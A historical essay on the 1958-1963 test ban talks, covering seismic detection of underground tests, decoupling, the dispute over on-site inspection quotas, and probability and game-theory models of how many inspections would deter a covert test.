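# Seven inspections or three: the dispute that blocked a comprehensive nuclear test ban in 1963, and what it implies for AI agreements

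## Why a ban on underground tests seemed to need inspectors

Between 1958 and 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain tried to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, a treaty ending nuclear explosions in every environment, but they could not agree on how to police it. By early 1963 the American government was asking for seven on-site inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet government was offering two or three. In each inspection, a foreign or international team would visit the place where a suspicious signal had originated. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed in August 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but left underground tests legal.

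Public pressure for a ban came from fallout. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called BRAVO contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. BRAVO's yield, the energy it released, was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) equates BRAVO with a thousand Hiroshima bombs, which puts the Hiroshima bomb at about 15 kilotons, or 15,000 tons of TNT. Most of the explosions the negotiators disagreed about were around that size or smaller. They would take place deep underground, where the fallout stays buried, so the reasons to forbid them were military and had little to do with public health. A government could go on developing weapons by testing underground, and President Kennedy wanted a full ban partly to discourage more countries from acquiring the bomb.

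### Signals from the air, the sea and the ground

Distant instruments can detect an explosion in the open air in several ways at once. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a declassified CIA article, describes the methods as scientists understood them in 1958. The blast sends out a pressure wave, which a good network of listening posts could record even from a one-kiloton bomb. Gamma rays from the explosion set off a radio pulse, though beyond about 1,000 kilometres it is hard to tell from a lightning flash. Radioactive debris drifts with the wind, and ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart would collect traces of it within 5 to 20 days. The oceans carry sound so well that instruments can register a small underwater explosion 10,000 kilometres away. Outer space was the least certain case, since neither side in 1958 would admit to any experience of detecting explosions there.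 The scientists discussed satellites with radiation detectors but made no specific recommendation.

The American government already ran its own monitoring system. A 1958 *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group*, published by the Office of the Historian, rated it excellent at detecting and identifying surface and air bursts of 10 kilotons or more in the Soviet Union and China. The working group thought a practical system could also cover all other tests except some small underground ones.

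Underground tests were the exception because deep rock traps the debris and blocks every other signal except the shaking of the ground, which earthquakes also cause.

A seismometer records that shaking. The fastest wave from any underground disturbance is the P-wave, a pulse that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. A station has to detect the pulse above the background noise of the ground. Analysts then have to work out which pulses at different stations came from the same event, which is difficult because earthquakes are so frequent. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the main technical history of these talks, count about ten a day worldwide with waves as large as those of a 1.7-kiloton bomb. Analysts can calculate where an event happened from the pulse's arrival times at several stations. They also have to identify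 what it was, and in 1958 they had only one accepted way to do that.

An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first motion at every station is a compression, which moves the ground up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other. The first pulse is then a compression in two quadrants around the source and a rarefaction, which moves the ground down, in the other two, according to a declassified American paper in the online archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. A single clear downward first motion therefore marks an earthquake. Upward first motion everywhere suggests a bomb, provided there are enough stations on different sides to rule out coincidence. The Western scientists wanted at least five with a strong signal.

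The method fails for small events. If noise hides the first upward motion, an analyst may mistake the downward motion that follows for the first and classify a bomb as an earthquake. Signals are also weak in a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from the source, because a layer in the upper mantle scatters the waves. This was one argument for stations inside the Soviet Union. Another was the risk of fraud, since a technician could switch a few wires and make a compression appear on the record as a rarefaction. These concerns led the West to insist on control posts, which were staffed seismic stations belonging to the treaty's own network, and led to a long quarrel over who would staff them.

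Seismologists state the size of a signal as a magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where one whole step means waves ten times as large. Magnitude describes the waves and yield describes the bomb, and converting one into the other takes a formula. The one American scientists were apparently using around 1959, according to Richards and Zavales, was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y,

with Y in kilotons. It gives magnitude 3.9 for one kiloton, about 4.4 for five and about 4.8 for twenty. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so a slight error in the formula changes the number of earthquakes that resemble a bomb of a given yield by a great deal.

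### The Conference of Experts

In July and August 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to decide what a monitoring network could do. They had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called RAINIER, conducted in Nevada the previous September.

*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which draws on the negotiating records and interviews with participants, describes how the conference settled on a network of control posts. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists, Harold Brown and Richard Latter, started from a stricter requirement, a 90 percent capability of detecting and identifying one-kiloton explosions, and arrived at about 650. Sir William Penney of Britain then presented a system that raised the threshold to five kilotons and needed 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships. Both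 sides accepted something close to it within a week.

So the figure of about 170 posts followed from a political choice of threshold. Someone had to decide how small a covert test, a secret explosion in breach of the ban, would have to be for the United States to accept missing it. Nobody had told the American scientists. Their chairman, James Fisk, asked Washington whether Penney's system carried an acceptable risk, but could not get an answer. The Soviet delegation, by contrast, included a senior diplomat.

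The conference's other famous figure was the experts' estimate that the network could recognise as natural about 90 percent of continental earthquakes with signals as strong as a five-kiloton bomb's. The rest, between 20 and 100 a year, would remain unidentified events, which distant instruments could not classify as earthquakes or explosions. People have often misread the figure as the chance of detecting a test. Burr and Montford write that the network would detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, and *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1958) said that cheaters would run a 90 percent risk of getting caught.

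A competent violator's explosion would not show the downward first motion of an earthquake. It would be left among the unidentified events, along with dozens of real earthquakes, and the chance of exposure would depend on how those events were followed up. Scoville argued that without site visits nobody could positively identify even a large underground explosion, because the government responsible could always call it an earthquake. He thought no violator could feel safe if inspectors visited the unexplained five-kiloton events and a random selection of smaller ones.

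The conference agreed that the international control organisation could send inspectors to such sites, but did not settle how the organisation would decide when to send them. The Western side wanted an inspection after every unidentified event. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

### The new data and the big hole

The agreement on the science lasted about four months. In September and October 1958, just before a pause in testing, the United States set off eight underground explosions in Nevada in the HARDTACK II series. Only two of them, of 5 and 19 kilotons, produced seismic records good enough for judging the network. American seismologists used these records to lower their estimate of RAINIER's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. By this estimate, an explosion of a given yield looked like a smaller earthquake than they had thought,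 and smaller earthquakes are more common. The seismologists also concluded that the first motion had to be three times as strong as the noise to be readable, not twice as strong, as the experts had assumed.

On 5 January 1959 the American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the 170 posts would perform only as well at 20 kilotons as the experts had expected them to at five. The number of unidentified events at the five-kiloton level would be at least ten times higher than the experts had said. Carl Romney, the Air Force seismologist who had led the analysis, told a Senate subcommittee that there would be 700 to 3,000 of these events a year, at least 100 of them in the Soviet Union and China. On those figures, a ban needed either many more stations or a great many inspections.

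The evidence was weak for so large a revision. Jacobson and Stein report that the scientists who first briefed the negotiators thought the change was within experimental error, and that some members of the President's Science Advisory Committee later felt they had approved it too hastily. The Soviet delegation first refused to look at the data, arguing that the seismometers differed from the type the experts had specified. When it did examine the data, late in 1959, it raised better objections. Fewer than thirty of the stations had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and the American average included stations in the shadow zone, whose weak readings lowered the estimate.

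Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that could pass for a five-kiloton explosion was approximately zero a year. Romney had assumed 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more, against a modern count of about 7,500. He had also underestimated the network's ability to reliably detect and identify weak events. The formula for converting magnitude to explosive yield was wrong for what became the main Soviet test site, where magnitude 4.75 corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons, not the roughly 19 that American officials assumed. Nobody could have known all this in 1959, when the Soviet Union had not yet tested underground. But a good part of the case for many inspections rested on these errors, which favored opponents of a ban. To Moscow, this looked like bad faith. Even Sir Michael Wright, a British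 delegate, later described the United States, in a contribution to Delcoigne's *The Test Ban Treaty*, as accepting the whole of the experts' report and then "reneging on essential parts of it."

The experts' report suffered a second setback when Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation found a theoretical way to muffle underground tests. Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore weapons laboratory and opposed a test ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways around the control system. An ordinary buried bomb crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it, which transfers energy efficiently into seismic waves. If the bomb hangs in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the waves are much weaker. Latter calculated that this technique, called decoupling, could shrink a signal by a factor of up to 300, so that a 300-kiloton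 explosion would look like a one-kiloton one. Hans Bethe, who supported a ban and had told the Geneva experts that muffling would not work, accepted the argument.

It was unclear how far the principle applied in practice. A panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner thought a tenfold reduction more likely. American trials with chemical explosives in 1960 supported the principle but suggested a factor below 300. Digging the hole was also hard, even without any need for secrecy. In 1962 American engineers planned a cavity for a bomb of just 100 tons (0.1 kilotons), expecting the work to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting on the cavity.

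Still, a joint group of British and American scientists concluded, in the *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group*, also from the Office of the Historian, that the "large hole" introduced "a new kind of uncertainty" and called for a re-examination of the Geneva system. According to Jacobson and Stein, most of the Western scientists took this possibility more seriously than the HARDTACK figures because they could see no effective remedy. On-site inspections would do little to help, since inspectors go where a signal has been detected and a well-muffled explosion might produce no signal. Soviet scientists at Geneva conceded that the idea was valid in theory, but their government asked why a country serious about a treaty was spending money on ways to cheat on it.

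### The moratorium and its end

The three powers opened talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and apart from two Soviet explosions in the first days of November, they all refrained from testing for almost three years, without a treaty or any inspection. France, which took no part in the talks, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. By that spring the three negotiating powers had agreed on the outline of a ban that would temporarily exempt small underground tests, and they hoped to settle the number of inspections at a summit in Paris that May. They lost that chance after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Soviet territory on 1 May. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began a huge test series that it had plainly been preparing for some time. One of the bombs yielded about 58 megatons. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks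 later and in the atmosphere the following April. The Soviet resumption was public, and better seismometers would not have prevented it. But an American panel under Bethe concluded that the Soviet Union had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium, and after that Western governments refused any further halt they could not police. The American negotiator Arthur Dean said in 1962 that his country's scientists had also recorded hundreds of signals during the moratorium, some of which might have looked like a secret test, and that the US government had kept silent so as not to upset the talks.

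### What inspectors would look for, and what Moscow feared

An inspection would begin with an unidentified event and a rough location. Scoville puts the expected error at about five miles in any direction, which leaves nearly 80 square miles, or 200 square kilometres, to search. The team would look for traces of the work a test requires: recently used mine shafts or tunnels, fresh excavation, signs of supply convoys, instruments and cabling. Empty country would be the easiest to search, since any human activity would stand out. Only a sample of radioactive rock would prove a violation, and the team might drill many hundreds of feet for one if suspicion was strong and the location was known closely enough.

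On-site inspection was a poor way of finding a bomb. One American seismologist, answering a Senate survey in 1958, advised anyone planning a secret test to pick wooded, earthquake-prone country near a working mine and to bring in the equipment by helicopter, which leaves no tracks. Inspectors could also be sent to the wrong place. In December 1961 the United States set off a three-kiloton explosion, called GNOME, in a salt formation in New Mexico. Richards and Zavales note that the seismic estimate placed it outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could have searched under a Soviet proposal, and at a depth of about 130 kilometres when the true figure was about 350 metres. No one can drill to 130 kilometres, so the event would have passed for an earthquake. Swedish scientists doubted that an inspection would often turn up radioactive debris, and American scientists increasingly came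 to agree. The value of inspections lay mainly in deterring governments from testing covertly, and it is hard to say how many inspections a year that would take.

Soviet leaders called inspections espionage. Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who wanted them were "seeking to introduce spies into USSR." Western negotiators answered that the host country could surround each visit with elaborate safeguards, and that inspectors would see only a minute part of the country. They were right about the size, since 200 square kilometres is about one part in 110,000 of the Soviet Union. But Khrushchev worried about what even a few foreigners might learn. If Moscow had let inspectors in, he wrote in his memoirs, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position." A country that depends on its rival overestimating its strength loses something when it opens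 its territory, whether or not it intends to cheat.

Soviet suspicion of Western motives had some basis. Burr and Montford find that the belief that inspection would help open up Soviet society did much to shape American thinking on it, and Air & Space Forces Magazine listed the opening of Russia to inspectors among the main advantages of a ban for the West. American U-2 planes had also been photographing Soviet territory without permission.

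Yet the Soviet refusal was never quite absolute. At the 1958 conference, Western scientists asked for aircraft to collect air samples over national territory. The Soviet delegation held out for weeks, evidently waiting for instructions from home, then agreed on terms that kept the flights under Soviet control. The planes would be Soviet and would fly routes set in advance, with foreign observers on board.

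## The Western demand for 12 to 20 inspections, and what a quota could detect

In December 1958, two months into the Geneva talks, the Western delegations proposed that inspectors visit every unidentified event that appeared to be five kilotons or larger, and a random fifth of the smaller ones. The HARDTACK figures arrived after this proposal. Jacobson and Stein calculate that, on Romney's estimates, the Soviet Union and China would have had to admit between 100 and 600 inspections a year unless the control network was improved. On 30 January 1959 the Soviet delegation listed decisions that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including the dispatch of an inspection team. A government could then have blocked an inspection that might expose it. Moscow would probably have wanted this veto anyway, but the new figures gave it another reason.

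### A number in place of a veto

The Soviet scientist Yevgeni Fedorov, who had led the Eastern side at the Conference of Experts and stayed in Geneva for the political talks, suggested a compromise. Early in 1959 he privately told the British negotiator David Ormsby-Gore that his government would find it hard to accept an unlimited number of inspections, but easier if it knew how many to expect each year. He suggested a fixed annual number, or inspection quota, and mentioned figures from about three to more than twenty. The two sides spent the next four years arguing over numbers within that range.

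Ormsby-Gore reported the conversation to London, and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, took the idea to Moscow at the end of February. According to Jacobson and Stein, he had either not discussed it with the Americans or was acting against their wishes. He gave Khrushchev the same wide range of figures. Khrushchev clearly liked the idea but did not commit himself. In March Macmillan explained the quota to President Eisenhower, a keen golfer, by comparing it to a bisque, an extra stroke that a player may claim at any point in the round. The inspecting side would likewise choose when to use its inspections.

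Eisenhower at first ignored the suggestion. On 13 April he offered Khrushchev a choice between a comprehensive ban without the veto and a ban on tests in the atmosphere alone. Khrushchev rejected the atmospheric ban and adopted Macmillan's idea of a quota. He wrote that a few inspections would be enough, since the possibility of one would deter a violator. His negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, then explained the procedure. If instruments recorded a suspicious event that met agreed criteria, the other side could ask for an inspection and a team would go without a vote.

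This seemed to remove the veto, but Tsarapkin attached conditions. The number had to be small, and the three governments had to settle it by bargaining, not as a percentage of the events that seismographs recorded. He said there would be no agreement if the West was going to talk of "thousands of earth tremors a year." Eisenhower and Macmillan replied on 5 May that they would explore the quota, but they wanted its size to bear some relation to what the control network could detect. The two sides had agreed to have a number, but Moscow saw it as a limit on foreign visits, while Washington saw it as a sample whose size should depend on the number of events it was drawn from.

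### One event in five

The Americans proposed their first figures on 11 February 1960. They would ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which they took to mean about 20 kilotons, and they offered two ways of calculating the quota. If the two sides agreed on criteria for calling an event unidentified, inspectors would visit 30 percent of the unidentified events. If not, inspectors would visit 20 percent of all the events that the network located. The American delegation expected either formula to give about twenty inspections a year in the Soviet Union. Both formulas give twenty only if the network located about 100 events a year and failed to identify about two-thirds of them.

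The United States would also accept a number of inspections, provided that the parties revised it at least once a year by applying the percentage to the events of the previous period. The number would still have depended on a percentage, which Tsarapkin had already ruled out.

Even so, the gap narrowed that spring. In March the Soviet Union accepted the threshold, on condition that everyone refrained from smaller tests while scientists worked on better detection methods. The Western powers agreed that inspectors could use the quota for events below the threshold as well as above it. But when the delegates broke off in May for the Paris summit, the Soviet delegation had still not named a figure. In a Senate debate on 23 March, Hubert Humphrey, the Senate's leading supporter of a ban, had said that the Soviet Union would have to accept between twenty and thirty inspections a year. Clinton Anderson,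 who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, replied that Soviet delegates had informally mentioned two or three.

On 26 July 1960, ten weeks after the summit collapsed, the Soviet Union officially proposed three inspections. In November Tsarapkin added that these inspections could not begin until the first group of control posts was complete, which he expected to take four years. The Western delegations wanted inspections to begin after two years.

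The Kennedy administration, which took office in January 1961, first asked for 20 inspections and offered the Soviet Union the right to 20 each in the United States and Britain. On 29 May Arthur Dean, the new American negotiator, proposed a sliding scale instead. The Soviet quota would be 12 if the network located no more than 60 events of magnitude 4.75 or above during the year. It would rise by one for every five further events, reaching its maximum of 20 at 100 events.

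The scale was meant to avoid a dispute over seismology by requiring one inspection for every five unidentified events. Dean (1963), in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, recalled that Soviet scientists had claimed no more than 60 such events a year in their country, while American scientists believed there were many more. The Soviet government would face 12 inspections if its scientists were right and up to 20 if the Americans were.

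Dean wrote of counting unidentified events, but the proposal's May 1961 scale counted located events, including those that seismologists could confidently call earthquakes. If two-thirds of located events stayed unidentified, as the American figures of 1960 implied, then 60 located events would leave only 40 in doubt, and 12 inspections would cover nearly a third of those. But inspectors could also choose from the far more numerous events below the threshold, which would lower that share. So nobody could say exactly what share of the suspicious events a quota of 12 would cover.

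The Soviet Union did not accept the scale. At their meeting in Vienna that June, Khrushchev told Kennedy that more than three inspections a year would amount to espionage. On 28 August Dean offered to drop the threshold and ban underground tests of every size if the Soviet Union would accept more control posts or more inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing four days later.

### Three, then none

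When the Geneva conference met again on 28 November 1961, the Soviet government also withdrew its offer of three inspections. It proposed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, with each country using its own instruments to monitor compliance. Underground tests would stop too, under a moratorium that nobody would check, until the powers agreed on a control system as part of general disarmament.

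The Soviet statement cited a precedent that was awkward for the West. Two days after the Soviet Union ended the moratorium, Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed an immediate ban on atmospheric tests without any international control. Jacobson and Stein describe the offer as serious, but say its main purpose was to embarrass Moscow, which was expected to refuse. Until then the West had always insisted on some international machinery, even for atmospheric tests. The Soviet delegation could now argue that the West itself considered national instruments good enough, though this argument did not apply to underground tests. The Western powers formally rejected the Soviet draft on 16 January 1962, and the conference adjourned for good on 29 January. The talks moved to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, a new forum in Geneva that included eight countries outside the two alliances.

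Meanwhile, American research was undermining the case for 12 to 20 inspections. In 1959 the Berkner panel recommended that the government spend more than $52 million on seismology over two years. This led to Project Vela, which began in autumn 1959 with $10 million for its first fiscal year. The Department of Defense ran it but, as Jacobson and Stein note, had little enthusiasm for a test ban and more urgent work to do. Vela had produced very little by early 1961, but the department announced results on 7 July 1962. Dean drew on them that autumn for the American position that better instruments, trained staff and a supervised network of stations would leave fewer unidentified earthquakes each year.

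The Western quota was a share of these events, so fewer events meant fewer inspections, but not necessarily none. Dean maintained that distant instruments still could not positively identify a nuclear explosion. Vela made it easier to identify a signal as an earthquake, but did not show how to prove that one of the remaining signals was a bomb.

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties to the committee. One banned tests everywhere except underground and required no inspectors. The other was a comprehensive ban with no threshold, on milder terms than those of 1961. The host country's nationals would now staff the control posts under international supervision, and there would be substantially fewer posts than the 19 or 21 the West had earlier wanted on Soviet territory. The executive officer of an international commission would certify that an event was unidentified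 and appoint a team to visit the site, and the host government would still have to let the team in.

The comprehensive draft did not say how many inspections could take place in a year. Dean said there was no point in discussing numbers until the Soviet Union had again accepted the principle of on-site inspection. This made sense as a bargaining position, but it left 12 to 20 as the West's last formal proposal, even though its own research had by then shown that figure to be too high. Soviet officials had to guess at the new figure, and Dean was soon discussing the calculations behind the old one in private with Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister.

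### What three or seven inspections could find

It is easy to work out what a quota of a given size would achieve if inspectors picked their sites by lot. Suppose that N unidentified events occur in a year, that k of them are covert tests and the rest earthquakes, and that inspectors visit n. Write C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things out of a. There are C(N, n) ways of choosing the sites, and C(N−k, n) of these miss every test. The chance of visiting at least one test is therefore

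P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n).

For a single test this is n/N. With 60 events, five of them tests, and three inspections, the chance of missing all five tests is (55 × 54 × 53)/(60 × 59 × 58), or 77 percent, so the chance of visiting at least one is 23 percent. The table gives this case and others.

| Unidentified events in the year | Inspections | Chance of visiting a single test | Chance of visiting at least one of five tests |
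|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 5% | 23% |
| 60 | 7 | 12% | 47% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | 69% |
| 100 | 20 | 20% | 68% |
| 20 | 3 | 15% | 60% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 72% |
| 20 | 7 | 35% | 92% |

The Western scale kept a violator's risk of inspection almost constant. With either 60 or 100 events, a single test had a one in five chance of being inspected, and a series of five tests had about a two in three chance of at least one inspection. Under the Soviet offer of three inspections, the chance for a single test would have fallen to one in twenty with 60 events.

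With 60 unidentified events a year, going from three inspections to seven roughly doubles the chance of catching a test. Reducing the number of events to 20 (an illustrative figure, not a result of Project Vela) helps more. Three inspections among 20 events do better than seven among 60, whether there is one test or five. Identifying forty more events a year as earthquakes would therefore have been worth more to the United States than four extra inspections. A quota of one-fifth of the events would also have fallen to four inspections, only one more than the Soviet Union had offered in 1960.

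The assumption of a random choice makes the quota look weaker than it was. Both sides had agreed that the inspecting side would select the events, and it would have had little reason to choose them at random. According to Dean, most Soviet earthquakes occurred in a few places: under the ocean south of Kamchatka, on the peninsula itself, in the Pamir mountains, west of Mongolia and near the Turkish border. An unexplained signal from anywhere else would have stood out. Satellites had also begun to photograph the Soviet Union, which made it harder to hide a drilling site or a new road. If such information allowed an analyst to set aside 40 of the 60 events, the odds would be the same as if there had been only 20.

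The violator could respond by testing in Kamchatka, where earthquakes are common. The treaty criteria that the Soviet delegation proposed in February 1960 might even have helped, because they would have exempted foreshocks and aftershocks from inspection. A government could have prepared a device in an earthquake zone, waited for a large natural shock, and fired the device soon afterward.

Other omissions make the quota look more effective than it was. The formula gives the chance that inspectors visit the right event, but they might still find no proof there. The search area could be in the wrong place, as it would have been for the GNOME explosion, or the team could search the right area and miss the shaft. If inspectors at a true test site found proof half the time, the chance of catching at least one of five tests among 60 events would fall from 23 to 12 percent with three inspections,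 and from 47 to 26 percent with seven. The formula also leaves out well-decoupled tests, which no quota would help to catch.

The table also does not show how much risk of being caught is enough to deter a government from testing. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) makes deterrence a central consideration in verification. Let g be what a government gains from an undetected test, L what it loses if it is caught, and p the chance of being caught. Testing is worthwhile only if (1−p)g is greater than pL. If the risk of being caught is 5 percent, the loss must therefore be more than 19 times the gain to deter testing. At 12 percent it must be more than seven times the gain, and at 20 percent more than four times.

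Nobody knew how much a violator would lose if caught. Khrushchev told the Supreme Soviet in January 1960 that violators would "cover themselves with shame," but the Western governments had little faith that shame would deter cheating. Jacobson and Stein observe that the West's main sanction, and perhaps its only one, was to resume testing, and that Western governments doubted they could do so without proof that would satisfy their own publics and the neutral countries. How much the threat of renewed American tests would have worried Moscow depends on why it wanted a ban. It would have lost a great deal if it hoped to stop American weapons development, but very little if it planned to leave the treaty soon.

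The number of tests matters too. One small explosion is easier to hide than a series, but it also teaches weapon designers less. If useful cheating would take several tests, even three inspections have some chance of detecting it, as the last column of the table shows.

### Dresher's inspection game

In practice, the signals would have arrived one at a time over the year, and the inspecting government would have had to decide each time whether to use an inspection or save it. The other government could have kept count of the inspections used. Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, analysed this problem during the negotiations in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). He considered an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a period of time or a series of events, giving seismic events under a test ban as an example. He also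 allowed for a violator tampering with the pool from which the inspector draws his sample. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, later treated the problem as a contest between a customs inspector and a smuggler. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces a branch of game theory to the arms control questions of the 1960s.

In the simplest version there are n periods left and the inspector has m inspections. The violator wants to carry out one test. If he tests in a period when the inspector comes, he is caught, the inspector scores +1 and the game ends. If he tests when nobody comes, the inspector scores −1. If he never tests, the score is 0. Let V(n, m) be the score that the inspector can expect when both sides play as well as possible. In each period both choose at the same time, and these are the inspector's scores:

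| | Violator waits | Violator tests |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | V(n−1, m−1) | +1 |
| Inspector holds back | V(n−1, m) | −1 |

This is a recursion, in which the value of a long game depends on the values of shorter ones. It ends in one of two cases. If the inspector has no inspections left, the violator can test safely, so V(n, 0) = −1. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can inspect in every period and the violator does not test, so V = 0.

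Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspector visits in the first period with probability p. If the violator waits, he can test safely in the second period whenever the inspector has already used the visit, so the inspector's expected score is −p. If the violator tests at once, it is p − (1−p), or 2p − 1. The inspector should choose p so that the two scores are equal, since otherwise the violator will pick the option that is worse for the inspector. That gives p = 1/3 and an expected score of −1/3. The violator's best strategy is also to test at once with probability 1/3. Out of nine such games, on average, one ends with the violator caught, four with a successful test, and four with no test.

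With this value in hand one can solve the game with three periods, where the score is −1/2, and so on upwards. Dresher found a general formula, which von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends to several violations and to different penalties. For one intended test it is

V(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

This assumes that the violator loses as much by being caught as he would gain by succeeding. If he loses b times as much, one multiplies each term C(n, i) in the denominator by b to the power m−i. The following table gives the results for the quotas in dispute, treating each unidentified event as one period. The last two columns show the violator's expected gain as a fraction of the value of a successful test.

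| Events in the year | Inspections | Expected gain if being caught costs as much as success brings | Expected gain if being caught costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 60 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

Three inspections among 20 events are again worth about as much as seven among 60. But the game also supports an argument for the American side that the simple formula does not. Seven inspections would have been only slightly better than three if Moscow had little to lose by exposure, but much better if it had a lot to lose, because a violator would have risked that loss more times.

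Dean complained in late 1962 that a quota of two or three would amount to one, since the United States could never let itself run out. The game partly supports him. Once the inspections are gone, the violator can test without risk, so an inspector with one visit left and twelve periods to go should use it in the next period with a probability of only 1 in 13. Von Stengel also shows, building on work by Michael Maschler in the 1960s, that an inspector does better if he can commit himself in advance to these odds. The violator then obeys the rules for as long as any inspections remain. An unused inspection would thus have deterred cheating, and a government that used up its annual quota by the summer would have had none left to deter cheating in the autumn.

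The game is as artificial as the formula. It assumes that an inspection that coincides with a test always succeeds, which overstates the quota's effectiveness. It also assumes that the inspector has no information about which events look suspicious, which understates it.

### How far the numbers were technical

Khrushchev's acceptance of a quota divided the administration when it reached Washington in April 1959. John McCone, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which built and tested American nuclear weapons, opposed the quota. He told his colleagues that the question was technical and that the experts should decide it. The State Department gave the quota qualified support and held that the question was political. Jacobson and Stein conclude that the technical and political judgements were intertwined.

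They can be separated to some extent. Seismologists can estimate how many events a given network will leave unidentified. They did this badly in 1959, but later evidence could correct them. The number of inspections can then be calculated for any desired chance of detection. But seismologists cannot determine what that chance should be, just as they could not determine the threshold in 1958. The Western fraction of one in five first appeared in the draft of December 1958, before the HARDTACK figures reached the conference. It reappeared in February 1960 and May 1961, although estimates of the number of events had changed several times. Nothing about earthquakes makes a fifth a better choice than a quarter or a tenth. The minimum of 12 was also a bargaining position, since it would have applied even if the network had located only 20 events in a year.

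Still, only the Western figure could change with new evidence. Three was at the bottom of Fedorov's range in 1959, and Tsarapkin proposed it in 1960 and Khrushchev defended it in Vienna. It was the number of foreign visits the Soviet government would tolerate, which didn't depend on discoveries about earthquakes. A government is entitled to set such a limit, but it meant that research could close the gap only by lowering the Western figure.

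A revised estimate of the number of unidentified seismic events could have closed most of the gap between the American and Soviet positions. At one inspection for every five events, the seven inspections that Washington was requesting by early 1963 correspond to 35 unidentified events a year, and Moscow's three correspond to 15. The difference is 20 events a year, and the American estimates of 1959 had been wrong by far more than that.

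## The conversations and letters of late 1962: did Washington signal that three would do?

For a year after November 1961 the Soviet Union offered no inspections. On 19 December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three a year, and said an American negotiator had already named a similar number. The American government denied this, and Khrushchev complained for months that the Americans had misled him. Either Washington raised its terms after he had met them, or the offer that revived the negotiations rested on a mistake.

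The Cuban missile crisis had changed the mood. The two governments had come close to nuclear war in October, and as the crisis ended, Kennedy and Khrushchev wrote in letters of 27 and 28 October that they hoped to settle the test ban too. Yuri Zhukov, a Soviet envoy, visited several prominent Americans on 31 October, including the White House spokesman Pierre Salinger. Dobrynin and Zhukov (1962) told Moscow in *Telegram from Soviet Ambasador to the USA A. Dobrynin* that all of them thought a Cuban settlement would open the way to a test ban. Zhukov (1962) reported in *Telegram from Soviet Envoy G. Zhukov to CC CPSU* that the American diplomat John McCloy told him the next day that a test ban should come first, and that Kennedy and Khrushchev might sign it in person. Neither telegram gives a number of inspections.

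### "Small", "modest" and "very few"

Other Americans had already told Soviet scientists and officials that the United States would want fewer inspections than before, without saying how many fewer. In September, scientists from both blocs met in London for the tenth Pugwash conference, one of a series of private meetings on science and world affairs. Three Americans and three Soviets proposed the black box, a sealed, unstaffed seismic recorder that one country would place on another's territory. They wrote that with enough data from such boxes, an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections." According to Jacobson and Stein, some of the American scientists also said privately that they thought very few inspections would satisfy the West.

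Kennedy used similar language in his reply to Khrushchev's letter of 28 September. He wrote that the black boxes would still have to be supplemented by "a modest number of on-site inspections," and that surely the two governments could agree on the number (*Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*).

The conversation that caused the most trouble took place in late October, between Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and Fedorov, the Soviet scientist who had first suggested a quota in 1959. They knew each other from Pugwash. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner was trying to restart the negotiations. He told Fedorov that if the Soviet Union returned to its earlier position and accepted a small number of inspections, he felt confident the United States could reduce its own figure, which was still at least 12. Once both sides had accepted the principle, he hoped they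 could agree on a number. Jacobson and Stein write that he did not mean to suggest that three or four would be enough.

Soviet delegates gave a different version in Geneva early in 1963. They said that Wiesner had met Fedorov twice, in Washington and in New York, and had told him that a quota of two or three inspections a year would open the way to an agreement. Western delegates denied most of the Soviet charges but never this one. They said only that "no official representative of the United States" had called two or three acceptable, although Wiesner was the president's science adviser. Jacobson and Stein think the failure to deny the charge damaged the American case with the eight countries outside the alliances, since Wiesner had explained the seismology to them.

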